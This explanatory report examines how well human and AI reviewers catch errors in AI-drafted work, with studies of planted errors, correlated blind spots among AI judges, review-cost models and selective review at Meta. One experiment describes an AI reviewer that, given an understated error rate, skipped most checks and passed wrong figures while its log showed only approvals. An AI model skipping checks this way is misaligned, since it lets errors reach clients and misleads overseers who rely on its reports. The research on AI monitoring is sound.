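Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran their own agents on research problems in several fields and had a fresh agent review each result. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked themselves, but estimated that a full review would take them months. Until somebody finishes that review, nobody will know how many errors the reviewing agents missed.

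### AI reviewers and planted errors

Many errors that a human reader catches can't be found with an exact rule, so the usual substitute is a second AI model that reads the draft. Litvak tested eleven such systems, some the same model at different settings, on ten psychology papers with ten planted errors each. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set to reason at length, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the eleven systems caught 93.

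Litvak made these errors difficult on purpose, after the models had found an earlier set too easily, so the models would probably catch a larger share of ordinary slips. The tests ran from March to June 2026, and newer models may do better. The counts are approximate because Litvak used another AI model to match comments to planted errors and only spot-checked the results. But a University of Chicago group that Litvak cites got a similar result when it planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, with its best system finding 71.6%.

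All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures, along with the details of their pre-registration, a plan researchers file before a study begins. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A careful human reviewer might have asked about this, though human reviewers miss most omissions too. Software could give a model the kind of checklist that helped junior reviewers, one question at a time.

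Litvak did not measure false alarms, which may be numerous. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Some of the other 441 comments may have been right, because the papers had faults of their own, but nobody checked.

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues describe a checker they built for AI research papers. One copy of GPT-5 looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and a second tries to remove false alarms. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that members of the team had written, and the checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on references to the wrong table or equation (53.8%). The researchers also reviewed 316 mistakes it had flagged in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Because they were judging their own tool, they may have confirmed too many.

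Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 263 mistakes in 60 peer-reviewed papers, or more than four per paper. Authors and reviewers had missed these mistakes or left them in. The researchers had chosen papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious, so the average paper probably has fewer. Most of the mistakes were minor, but the researchers judged that 86 could change a result or mislead a reader, and the checker had marked 62 of those as serious. An AI reviewer can evidently find mistakes that remain after human review, but the study doesn't show how many of the mistakes caught by human reviewers an AI would also have found.

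A department checking letters should not expect 83% of flags to be right, because the papers were full of mistakes, which makes it easier for a flag to be right. If 1% of 10,000 letters are wrong, a checker that catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 2% of the sound ones will flag 60 wrong letters and 198 sound ones, so only 23% of its flags will be right. If the department automatically blocks every flagged letter, it will delay about three sound letters for each faulty one it stops. If a person reads the flagged letters, the department still has human review, but of 258 letters instead of 10,000.

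### When AI reviewers make the same mistakes

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to miss the same errors. If Litvak's eleven systems had missed errors independently, each at its observed rate, only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped them all. The actual figure was seven in 100. Some errors are harder for any reviewer to catch, and several of the systems were versions of one model, which helps explain the overlap. An organisation that multiplied the miss rates to predict how many errors would get through would have greatly underestimated the number.

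The finding that nine AI judges are worth about two comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had answered the same question, and Kohli counted the most popular human answer as correct. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

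*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If the judges' errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and nine judges count as nine. If they always err on the same items, φ is 1 and nine judges count as one. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

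A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the vote did worse than the best model (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). This comparison favors the single model a little, since nobody knows which model is best until they have the answers. All nine models agreed on 319 of the first 1,000 pairs, but they were wrong on 29 of those.

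Kohli also reports a higher measure for human annotators, 4.0 to 5.8 votes across the three sets, which suggests that people share fewer errors than models do. However, human annotators also chose the correct answer by vote, so on an ambiguous sentence nine models might be counted as wrong for sharing a reasonable interpretation that most people didn't choose.

Using different kinds of model reduces shared errors only slightly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two versions of the same model that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. A second model that screens the first one's headlines, as in the Norwegian newsrooms, probably shares some of its blind spots.

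For catching errors, the effect of correlation is easy to work out with two checkers. If each misses a share *m* of the errors, the share that both miss is

*m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*)

If each checker misses 40% of errors (*m* = 40%) and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss the same 16%, so together they catch 84 errors in 100. With Kohli's correlation of 0.391, both miss about 25%, and together they catch about 75. The second checker then adds about 15 catches to the first one's 60, instead of the 24 it would add if their misses were uncorrelated.

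These results seem to conflict with Litvak's, where combining systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. They differ mostly because Litvak counted an error as caught if any system flagged it, whereas a majority vote discards an error that only one judge notices. But acting on every flag also means dealing with every false alarm. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, presumably with many duplicates, and someone has to do the human review of sorting through them.

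### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

AI reviewers don't get tired, but they can still skip checks. Lijo tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review one-page financial briefs written by a smaller model. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and the reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. The reviewer was told to count each lookup as three minutes lost and each error that reached the client as ten hours lost. By that count, checking all nine figures is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

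In the main comparison, the reviewer received the same 40 briefs under different instructions. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in twelve (30%) of the briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it caught all twelve. When Lijo told it that the drafter erred in only 3% of briefs, it made no lookups for 29 of the 40 and let nine wrong figures through, which is 22.5% of the briefs. Understating the error rate in the instructions lowered the catch rate from 100% to 25%.

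The reviewer had followed its instructions sensibly, since the false error rate of 3% was below the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile. It could also recognise the errors. It corrected every wrong figure that was exposed by a line it looked up, and errors escaped only in briefs where it had not looked up such a line. By the time values in its instructions, the false error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors.

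In a third version, Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but the warning did little good. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Seven wrong figures were missed. A more reliable remedy is for software to block the release of a brief until the reviewer has looked up all nine lines, so that the model doesn't decide whether to check them. In a separate part of the experiment, reviewers given a fixed number of lookups caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine.

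The experiment tested only one reviewer model and was too small to detect anything but large effects. Few real reviewers, human or AI, have instructions that state how serious a mistake would be. Error rates go out of date easily. A team might measure 3% in the spring, put that figure in the reviewer's instructions, and then start using the drafter for a harder kind of letter. The reviewer would check less even though errors were more likely, and its log would show only approvals.

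### People and AI on the same material

Direct comparisons of humans and AI give different results depending on what the reviewers judge. AI can be stricter about factual accuracy. In the vendor's preprint on medical notes, the automated reviewer flagged about four times as many notes as unaided clinicians did. But people did better on matters of judgement in the best-documented comparison.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research is better. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and discussed their disagreements in pairs. The test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart, counting only scores that researchers felt strongly confident about. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing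 and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's score is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure also needs care, because researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement reached 77% only after they had talked and Baig and colleagues had removed the close calls. A single reviewer working alone, as most reviewers of AI drafts do, may therefore be no better a guide than the model. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave both the researchers and the model too little to work with. By the commenter's rough estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal,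 and the model used little text to reason and could not search the web.

Baig and colleagues could compare the models only with the researchers' opinion, not with results showing which proposals worked better. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore score lower for disagreeing with them. Decisions about letters are often just as hard to check. If a reviewer thinks a grieving customer should get a phone call instead of an email, usually nobody finds out whether the email would have done just as well.

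The wording of the instructions can also greatly change an AI reviewer's verdicts. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether research proposals were sound with those of experts. With standard instructions, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, rejected only 5.4% of the proposals that the experts considered weak, and none of the good ones. With stricter instructions, it rejected 55.6% of the weak proposals and 25.6% of the good ones. The stricter results give a *d′* of about 0.8, less than half that of the invented human reviewer in the first table. An organisation that replaces a human reader with a model is therefore also choosing, perhaps without realising it, how many good drafts its instructions will hold up.

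### Correction after release

An error that gets past every check may still be correctable, but someone has to find it first, which can take years even when experts read the work. Bianchi and colleagues examined a 2018 conference paper that described a dataset as containing 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. The mistake was still there when their checker flagged it about seven years later. Flagging it didn't correct the paper, and because the study paraphrases the passage and calls the dataset "XYZ", someone relying on the original paper wouldn't learn of the mistake from the study. The checker's suggested corrections were right for 75.8% of the mistakes, so a person would have to check those as well.

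On a web page, the damage depends on how many people read it before the fix. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a news summary gets 10,000 readers and that the number arriving per hour halves every six hours. The share who see the uncorrected version is

1 − 2<sup>−*t*/6</sup>

where *t* is the number of hours until the fix. After one hour, about 1,100 people have read the error. After six hours, it is 5,000, and after a day about 9,400. A correction notice then appears on a page that most of these people have no reason to open again. Reviewing the summary for two minutes before publication would have protected all 10,000, if the reviewer had caught the error.

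The sender of a letter knows who received the error and can write to them again. Whether this helps depends on what the recipient has done in the meantime. If a letter gives a parent 30 days to appeal when the rules allow 14, a second letter in the first week repairs the mistake completely. The department in the earlier example relied on complaints and took more than six months to learn of a wrong deadline. By then, most of the affected parents would have lost their right to appeal.

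| Release | What the organisation can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Change the text and add a notice | What earlier readers believed or passed on |
| Letter or email | Write to the recipient again | What the recipient did, or failed to do, before the second letter |
| Payment | Ask for an overpayment back, or make up a shortfall | Money the recipient has spent, or bills missed while waiting |
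| Code change | Restore the earlier version | Data that the faulty version deleted or messages it sent |
| Disclosure of private information | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient's knowledge of it |

Underpayments are easier to correct than overpayments. A customer who receives £50 too little will probably complain, and the company can send the rest, but one who receives £500 too much may say nothing, and recovering the money could cost more than it is worth. Complaints are therefore a better way to correct mistakes that hurt the customer than mistakes that hurt the company, and they don't work for either if the customer doesn't know the right amount.

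Organisations can look for errors themselves instead of waiting for complaints. Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker over 2,500 published papers, some of them seven years old. A department could do the same with last year's letters each time a better model becomes available. The new check would find some errors that the old one missed, though both would miss some of the same errors. Someone should read the flagged letters before corrections go out, because a mistaken correction would replace the right deadline with a wrong one. For letters about refunds or opening hours, finding the error a few months late may still be useful.

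Later correction can't undo a disclosure. If a clinic sends an AI draft that includes another patient's diagnosis, it can apologise and warn that patient, but the recipient will still know the diagnosis. Some leaked secrets can be made useless, as when a company changes a password within minutes, but a patient can't change a diagnosis.

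## How can the loss be estimated for a given workflow?

A first estimate of the loss requires four numbers: how many drafts there are, what share contain an error, what share of those errors automated checks stop, and what share of the rest the human reviewer catches. Most organisations know only the first, but they can measure the other three. The loss also depends heavily on how much harm a released error does, which is usually the hardest figure to estimate.

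### How many more errors go out

Suppose a department has AI draft 1,000 messages (the figures are invented), and 50 of them contain one error that matters. Automated checks stop 30 of those, which staff rewrite whether or not the department has a reader. The other 970 drafts go to the reader, and 20 of them contain an error that matters. Without a reader, all 20 errors go out. Removing a reader who catches a third of them, about the rate among physicians editing AI replies to patients, therefore lets through about 7 more errors. Removing one who catches 80% lets through 16 more.

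In general,

escaped errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*)

where *N* is the number of drafts, *e* the draft error rate, *a* the share of errors that automated checks stop and *s* the reader's catch rate on what remains. Without a reader, *s* is 0 and the last factor disappears. Removing the reader therefore multiplies escaped errors by

1 / (1 − *s*)

which is 1.5 for a catch rate of a third, 5 for 80% and 10 for 90%. The draft error rate cancels out, so a better model reduces the number of extra errors but leaves the multiplier alone.

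Engineers who design chemical plants call this quantity a risk reduction factor. According to a presentation by Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), they may claim a factor of less than 10 for a plant's basic control system, which includes the actions of its operators. That corresponds to a catch rate below 90%, so a department that assumes its reader catches 90% or more of errors should have good evidence.

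The result holds only if *s* is the catch rate on errors that get past the automated checks, which are probably harder to catch than average. For example, a reader might catch 28 of the 30 errors the software stops and 12 of the 20 it misses. That is 80% overall, but removing this reader lets out 12 more errors, not the 16 you would get by applying 80% to the 20 missed errors. The result also assumes that the drafts and the automated checks stay the same after the reader leaves.

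Finally, the formula assumes that the reader never adds an error. If the reader adds one per 1,000 messages, the better reader's multiplier falls from 5 to 4 and the weaker reader's from 1.5 to 1.4. Added errors matter more as drafts improve. If only one draft in 1,000 were wrong, even the better reader would add slightly more errors than they removed. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists false corrections among the things to measure about reviewers, along with false acceptances, review time and the share of cases they can't resolve.

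### Adding the costs

To compare errors with reading time, the department needs both in the same unit. Suppose half of the escaped errors can be undone, at a cost of 200 minutes each for the complaint, the second letter and the customer's trouble. The other half can't be undone and cost 1,000 minutes each. The average cost, *c*, is 600 minutes. An error the reader catches takes *R* = 10 minutes to repair. In minutes, the reader is worth

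(errors caught − errors added) × *c* − errors caught × *R* − reading time

The table compares a quick read of two minutes per message, which catches a third of the errors, with a careful check of eight minutes, which catches 80%. Each reader adds one error. The figures are the hours gained or lost per 1,000 messages when a reader is used.

| Average cost of an escaped error | Quick read | Careful check |
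|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | −15 | −82 |
| 600 minutes | +23 | +18 |
| 3,000 minutes | +250 | +618 |

At 200 minutes per error, the department would do better without a reader, and the careful check wastes more time than the other check. At 3,000 minutes per error, the careful check is clearly best.

Few organisations can say whether the loss from an error is equivalent to 200 minutes or 3,000. Michel Baudin's blog post *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), which is about factory inspection, points out that the largest part of the loss is often damage to the company's reputation. Instead of choosing a figure, Lijo calculates the loss per error at which the decision changes, by dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors. Removing the quick reader saves about 2,000 minutes and lets out 5.7 more errors, allowing for the one the reader would have added, so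 it is worthwhile only if the loss from an escaped error is less than about 350 minutes. For the careful check, the figure is about 530. A manager may find it easier to judge whether the loss from a wrong letter is more than six hours than to estimate it exactly.

### When checking pays

A reader who spends longer on a draft catches more, but each additional minute usually adds less than the one before. Lijo's model of checking starts from this, using search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the American navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

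*s* = 1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the mean time it takes to find an error that is there. (It has nothing to do with the kappa that measures agreement.) With κ at 5 minutes, the reader catches 33% of errors in two minutes and 80% in eight, which is where the reading times in the table come from.

Let *q* be the share of drafts reaching the reader that contain an error. At the start, the reader finds errors at a rate of *q*/κ per minute, and each one found saves *c* − *R* minutes. Starting to read is worthwhile only if the expected saving is greater than the time spent, so

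*q* (*c* − *R*) / κ > 1, or *q* > κ / (*c* − *R*)

With κ = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. In the department's case *q* is 20 in 970, or about 2.1%, which is above the threshold, so the drafts are worth checking. The best time to stop is when the share of drafts with an unfound error has fallen to 0.85%. That takes κ ln(*q*/0.85%), or about 4.4 minutes per draft, and leaves about 8 of the 20 errors unfound. Neither reader was worth much at 600 minutes per error, because the quick one stops too early and the careful one goes on too long.

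In this model, as long as *q* stays above the threshold, a better AI system saves reading time but doesn't reduce the number of escaped errors. If *q* fell from 2.1% to 1%, the ideal reader would spend under a minute on each draft instead of 4.4 minutes, and about 8 errors would still escape.

W. Edwards Deming, the quality-control statistician, proposed a simpler rule for factories in 1986. As Michel Baudin's blog explains it, a factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Otherwise it should inspect none. If inspecting a part takes two minutes and accepting a defective one loses 600 minutes, the threshold is 0.33%. But the rule assumes that inspection is always right. If a reader catches only a third of errors, the threshold rises to 1.0%.

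### How far to trust the model

Lijo's model comes from a single-author preprint, and some of its assumptions fail. It implies that a reader with enough time finds every error. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019), which reviews experiments on people looking for military targets, supports the exponential curve for a bright spot on a plain background. In more cluttered scenes, the chance of success often levels off below 100%, however long the observer looks. Skill also varied widely, and in one experiment with 42 observers, the best were 75% to 85% faster than average.

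Something similar must happen with drafts, since rereading won't reveal a wrong deadline to a reader who believes it is right. If the reader can recognise only half of the errors, the threshold doubles to 1.7%. The lowest worthwhile escape rate becomes *q*/2 plus 0.85%, so a better AI system does reduce escaped errors after all. Lijo's odd consequence holds only if the reader can recognise every error.

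Lijo also calculated the effects of some other changes. If the reader stops at the first error found, the escape rate is 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong and 0.60% when 30% are, so the result barely changes at low error rates. With differently shaped detection curves, the formula for the ideal reading time fails. Checking less still never improves the work of a reader who trusts the drafter too much.

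The least realistic assumption seems to be that the reader takes the full loss from an error into account. A clerk may lose one hour to a mistake when the department and the customer lose ten. The clerk's threshold is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, so with 2.1% of drafts wrong it makes sense for the clerk not to read them at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking the result. A very small difference in how well two workers can check may lead one to check and the other not to. In one example, where people succeed at the task 75% of the time and the AI 65%, a worker who finds the task laborious gains by giving it to the AI without checking the result, while the employer loses.

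The only direct test of Lijo's model used an AI reviewer that was told the true error rate. The model predicts that checking increases gradually as errors become more common. The reviewer did check more, but in 96% of its reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine figures. Nobody has yet tested with human reviewers whether escaped errors stay level as the AI under review improves.

Lijo also advises anyone unsure of an AI system's error rate to err on the side of suspicion, but when the drafter is fairly good and its errors are moderately serious, too much suspicion loses more time than too much trust. With the values above, a reader who thinks the system is ten times better than it is loses 33.5 minutes per draft, and one who thinks it is ten times worse loses only 7. However, the 33.5-minute figure applies only if more than 8.5% of drafts are wrong. At the department's rate of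 2.1%, the trusting reader skips the check and loses about 2.7 minutes per draft, while the suspicious reader still loses 7.

### How many clean drafts are enough

To stop checking on the strength of this threshold, the department has to show that fewer than 0.85% of its drafts are wrong. A short run without errors proves little. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *k* independent drafts are all clean is (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The usual standard is to require a run so long that a system at the threshold would manage it less than 5% of the time:

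(1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *k* ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 3/*q*

For 0.85%, this gives 352 drafts, all of which must be audited and found clean. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, well below the threshold, would pass only about 17% of the time. To give a good system a fair chance of passing, a team needs a larger audit, with the number of permitted errors fixed in advance.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor finds every error. If the auditor finds half, the department needs about 700 clean drafts.

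Similar drafts provide less evidence about the error rate than independent ones, because they tend to be right or wrong together. *VeRA* (2026), which describes a system for generating new versions of mathematics problems, reports an audit that found no errors in 209 generated items. If the items were independent, the error rate would be below 1.4% with 95% confidence. But they came from 149 families, each sharing one program for working out the answer, and counting each family once raises the limit to 2.0%. The problem is greater in Lijo's own example, where the 140 error-free briefs were based on only 20 sets of company filings. Treated as independent, the briefs put the error rate below 2.1%. That is under the 4.5% at which a full check became worthwhile in that experiment, so Lijo concludes that the review could have been skipped. But if briefs from the same filings were always right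 or wrong together, the limit would be about 14%.

A clean audit covers only the system and the kind of work the team audited. Papadakis, who applied Deming's rule to several manufacturing cases, stresses that the rule depends on a stable process under continuous monitoring. In several of those cases, the process never became good enough, and the factory had to keep inspecting everything. An AI workflow is less stable than most production lines, so a clean audit goes out of date sooner.

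### Rare disasters and uncertain numbers

An average loss estimated from a trial can leave out rare, severe errors. Suppose one message in 10,000 sends a person's private details to a stranger, and each such leak causes a loss equivalent to 5,000 hours. The expected loss from leaks is then 500 hours per 1,000 messages, compared with 200 hours from the 20 ordinary errors. Yet about nine in ten batches of 1,000 messages would contain no leak, so a trial of ordinary size would probably miss the largest part of the loss.

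A reader's overall catch rate is then a poor measure of their value. A reader who catches a third of the ordinary errors and no leaks prevents about 67 hours of harm per 1,000 messages, while one who catches 80% of the leaks and nothing else prevents 400 hours, despite an overall catch rate of 0.4%. Showing that leaks occur in fewer than one message in 10,000 would require auditing about 30,000 messages and finding no leaks, so it makes more sense to deny the drafting software access to other people's records than to measure how often it leaks them.

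The cost of errors can also jump at a threshold. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* explains that from October 2027 American states will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of food-assistance benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. A few more errors could cost a state just under 6% hundreds of millions of dollars, while a state at 3% could make the same number of extra errors and pay no penalty.

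Even without rare disasters, uncertain inputs produce a wide range of estimates. Suppose the department knows only that its draft error rate is between 3% and 8%, that automated checks let through 30% to 60% of errors, and that the reader catches 20% to 50% of those. Removing the reader would then add between 1.8 errors per 1,000 messages, if all three figures are at their lowest, and 24, if all are at their highest. All three are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, a more reasonable range is about 3 to 14.

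If each error might take up anywhere from 200 to 1,800 minutes, the extra errors take up between about 17 and 250 hours. Knowing the catch rate exactly would narrow this from a 14-fold range to a 12-fold one, while knowing the time per error exactly would narrow it to less than five-fold. A department in this position should find out what happened to customers who received wrong letters before it spends much on measuring its reader's catch rate.

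The estimate also needs a definition of what counts as an error. *One note in three* found that omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in AI-written medical notes, while earlier audits put the share at 54% to 86%. The paper attributes much of the gap to its stricter standard. Its panel confirmed only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected inventions.

### Measuring the loss

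The easiest way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors and count how many readers find. If they find 33 of 100, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 24% and 43%. The result also depends on the mix of errors. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of planted figures that belonged to another company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error.

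The department can also audit the same drafts before and after the reader reviews them, much as in the study of dictated medical notes. This shows which errors the reader caught, missed and added, and nothing has to be released unread. But it can't show whether people work differently when there is no reader.

For that, the department has to release some messages unread, chosen at random. A workable test would go as follows:

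1. Choose a class of low-risk messages, such as replies about opening hours, whose errors the department can correct later.
2. Decide how many extra errors would be acceptable, as the mammography trial did, before anyone sees results.
3. Let software assign each message at random to go out with or without review. Keep the reader's workload at its normal level, since a reader with half as many messages may check them more carefully.
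4. Give an auditor the final messages from both groups, with the sources but without edit marks or any sign of which group they came from.
5. Compare the share of messages with an error in the two groups, along with the staff time each group took.

An auditor who misses the same share of errors in both groups will understate the difference, but can't create one that doesn't exist.

The number of messages needed depends on what share of errors the reader catches. If 2% of messages contain an error and the reader catches 80% of those errors, 0.4% of reviewed messages will still contain one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the department needs about 720 messages in each group. If the reader catches only a third of the errors, the rate after review is 1.3%, and each group needs about 5,800 messages. Releasing that many unread would let out about 39 additional errors. The auditor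 could prevent this by checking the unread group just before release, but that would delay the messages. A small team will usually learn more from planted errors and a before-and-after audit.

Auditors often check a larger share of the messages that software has flagged than of the others, which is sensible but distorts the figures unless they correct for it. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) found substantial bias in simulated audits of medical records that ignored this difference. Suppose the department audits all 30 messages its software stopped and finds an error in each, then audits a tenth of the 970 others and finds 2 errors. Each of those 2 represents ten, so the best estimate is that the software stops 30 of 50 errors, or 60%. Adding the raw counts would give 30 of 32, or 94%.

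Auditors miss errors too, and the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many. If one auditor finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 8 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, one more than the 14 they found between them. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that the method needs at least four inspectors to work well. The method also underestimates the total when auditors tend to miss the same errors.

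Long documents need more auditing than short ones. If a report has 100 claims and one is wrong, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If the report has 20 claims, the chance is 50%. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) recommends checking more claims in longer documents or limiting document length.

### Reviewing only some of the work

The department can review only some of the drafts. If those drafts contain a share *g* of the errors and the reviewer catches a share *s* of those, the share that escapes is 1 − *gs*. The table assumes that software can rank the 970 drafts by risk and that the riskiest fifth contains 12 of the 20 errors. It leaves out errors the reviewer adds.

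| Review | Reading time, minutes | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| Quick read of every draft | 1,940 | 13.3 |
| Careful check of every draft | 7,760 | 4 |
| Careful check of a random fifth | 1,552 | 16.8 |
| Careful check of the riskiest fifth | 1,552 | 10.4 |

Checking the riskiest fifth of drafts carefully takes less time than skimming all of them, but it stops more errors only if that fifth contains more than about 42% of the errors. If it does, a department whose reader mostly skims could stop reviewing the other four-fifths and still send out fewer mistakes.

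Ranking that good may be hard to achieve for the errors that matter most, those the AI states with confidence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on financial questions. Reviewing the 20% of answers whose output looked least certain caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors, while reviewing a random 20% would have caught about 20%. Ranking by signals from inside the model caught 26% to 40%, still short of 42%.

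*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much output people would have to check to keep the remaining error rate at 1%. The test covered four families of models doing document work typical of financial firms. When the AI didn't indicate its confidence, people had to check everything. When it cited sources and stated its confidence, they had to check only 49%, and the error rate stayed at or below 1% in 17 of 20 cases. On summaries of real fund documents, though, stated confidence was almost useless for telling correct output from incorrect output.

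Ahuja's calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error in what they check. The plain version of the AI was wrong 3.8% of the time. A reviewer who caught only a third of its errors would leave 2.5% of the output wrong even after checking all of it, which is above the 1% limit.

A low error rate among the drafts that skip review can also hide a subgroup with many errors. In *DelistBench* (2026), AI systems filled in a database of corporate events, and software accepted the records it judged safe. One model's accepted records had an error rate of 3.7% overall, but nearly all the accepted records had no event to report. Among the few that reported an event, between 44% and 71% were wrong, depending on the model. Another model's error rate reached 6.8% on new records, above the researchers' 5% target. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends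 setting the limits beforehand and keeping full review if no cut-off meets them, instead of relaxing the cut-off after seeing the errors.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking answers for review by a score that multiplies the chance that an answer is wrong by how serious the error is and how easily a reviewer could fix it, then divides by the time the review takes. Park and colleagues tested the score on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Almost all the answers sent to review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by the score. But ranking by risk selected about 43 that could be corrected from the available evidence, while ranking by the score selected about 102. The score also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because those were harder to fix. Park and colleagues gave no credit for stopping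 an answer without correcting it. A reviewer who can hold back a letter can prevent harm without knowing the right answer, so a department should probably give less weight to how easy an error is to fix.

Pointing the reviewer to a specific problem may save more time than just ranking cases by risk. In the simulation of food-assistance payments, ranking alone cost about seven times as much as ranking combined with AI flags for possible errors. Much of this difference follows from the assumptions that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time.

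The largest example of selective review in use is RADAR, a system at Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000. A change written by an AI agent can go in without human review if its source has a good record over the past 60 days, a risk model scores the change as low-risk, and an AI reviewer finds no danger in it. The system then waits a set time in which a person can object. Changes that RADAR reviewed were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents one-fiftieth as often.

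Those ratios don't show that human review was unnecessary, because RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble, which would probably have had fewer incidents under any kind of review. Adams and colleagues say the comparison is not causal. They give more direct evidence in a footnote. Experts examined every incident, and none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean a person would not have caught them either. Meta could test this by sending a random tenth of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results.

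Reviewing a random sample prevents few errors. In the factory example on Michel Baudin's blog, inspecting 260 parts from a batch of 1,000 raises the chance that the batch is free of defects from 99.6% to 99.7%. But a sample can reveal changes. If the department carefully audits 48 of every 970 messages and the error rate jumps from 2% to 10%, the sample will contain an average of about five wrong messages instead of about one. A risk model trained on old errors might give a new kind of error a low score every time, whereas a random sample will eventually include it. The department could have its reader check the riskiest fifth and a small random sample of the rest, to find out whether leaving the others unread is still safe.
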